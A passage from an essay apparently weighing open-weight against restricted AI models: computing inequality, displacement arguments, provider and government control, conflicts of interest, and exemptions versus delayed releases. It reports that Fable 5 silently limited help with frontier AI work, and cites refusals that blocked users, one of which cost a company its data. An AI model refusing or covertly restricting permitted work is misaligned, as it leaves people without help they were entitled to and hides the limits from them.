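Any larger effect would probably take years to appear. A government choosing a model for its tax office may remember that a US order made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide in one evening, even if its programmers went back to Claude in July. That is a plausible harm from the order, but it can't be measured from June's traffic.

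### Countries without their own computing

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open-weight models could make the world less safe. Gomes starts from the unequal distribution of computing, citing a count in which only 39 countries have public cloud data centres and 30 of those countries offer the chips used for AI. Most countries can't train a leading model, but they can download a small one and run it on ordinary servers. Without open weights, a health ministry in such a country might have to send its data to a foreign company to use AI.

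Gomes also expects that if governments restrict access without offering an alternative, people will turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, where nobody supervises them. Governments would then know less about how people use AI, without having reduced the danger by much.

The point about computing is convincing for small models but weaker for the largest, which a country without data centres can't run anyway. Restricting only the most capable models would therefore preserve most of this benefit, at least until similar abilities fit into smaller models.

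The evidence for displacement is less direct. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people get around rules, but neither measures what happens when a government restricts weights, since the first concerns hardware and the second public tools that employers had banned. They also don't show how many people obeyed. If a rule stops 80 of 100 users and the other 20 continue in secret, those 20 may be harder to monitor, but there are far fewer users than before.

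Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer is already unsupervised, so a restriction can't make that use harder to see. The argument that restrictions would move use somewhere less supervised is stronger for hosted models, whose providers keep records, and for companies that host open-weight models for others.

Gomes proposes keeping weights open and building controls into AI chips, overseen by an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. These controls would do little about small models that run on ordinary servers, which are the most useful models for countries without AI chips. They could also let foreign governments switch off a country's computers. Gomes acknowledges this danger and would limit it by requiring several parties to agree. Gomes also accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. The argument therefore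 supports only a modest claim, that a restriction works better when people have a lawful alternative.

### Who decides what a model may do?

If only a few companies offer the most capable models, those companies decide what everyone else may use them for. This can go wrong, as it did when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with limits on help with developing frontier AI models and did not tell users when the limits applied. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Few people were affected, but some were potential competitors, and they could not tell that their help was being limited. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible.

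Access restrictions also give governments power. American officials reached every Fable 5 user in the world through one company. Forkast reports that the US government limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 vetted organisations. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Anthropic's highest level of security access, so American officials influence which foreign defenders get the best tools. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, as saying that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission".

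Open weights spread control over AI less widely than the name suggests, because a handful of developers train the leading models and any of them could keep its next one private. But they can't take back a model they have already published. This is why a dangerous release is so serious, and it also protects a hospital or a newspaper from losing a model it depends on.

Nearly everyone in this argument has money at stake. Nvidia gains chip customers when thousands of organisations run their own models instead of paying a few large companies for access to theirs. Its agreed purchase of Hugging Face would also give it the main site for distributing open-weight models. Z.ai, which according to Axios promoted GLM-5.3 as an "open shield" for defenders, sells hosted access to the models it releases for free.

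Anthropic sells hosted models and would gain if strong free competitors became scarcer. It wants regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers", but equal rules could still favour it. For example, if every developer had to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, a hosted provider could comply but an open-weight developer could not. However, Anthropic opposes a ban on open-weight models and has delayed its own releases, somewhat to its disadvantage.

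These interests are a reason to check factual claims, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3, and some of the checks are simple. Hugging Face could name the models that refused and publish some of the blocked requests, with the sensitive parts removed, so others could see whether the filters were unreasonable.

### Exemptions and irreversible releases

Those who favour restriction reply that providers can reduce many of these drawbacks by making exceptions. Mboizi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* that OpenAI will spend $1 billion on subsidised access, training and support for verified defenders, and aims for them to use it within six months. A provider can also loosen a restriction that proves too strict, as Anthropic did with biology, but it can't take back model weights once it has released them.

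Delaying a release can be worthwhile even when the danger is uncertain. Suppose another month of testing costs legitimate users $10 million, but might reveal a problem that would have caused $10 billion of harm after release. The month is worth its cost if the chance of finding such a problem is higher than one in a thousand. Nobody knows the real figures, but when the possible harm is much larger than the cost of waiting, even a small chance of preventing it can justify a delay. The case for delay is weaker if it goes on for years, or if an equally capable model is already available to download.

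Delay can also do permanent damage, such as when a company permanently loses its data because a model refused to help. Exemptions suit some users much better than others. A security firm can prove what it does. An independent researcher can apply to Anthropic's programme too, but only for the lowest of its three levels. A novelist or someone with an embarrassing medical question has no licence to show, so a provider can help them only by making its filters more accurate or by accepting more risk from all users.
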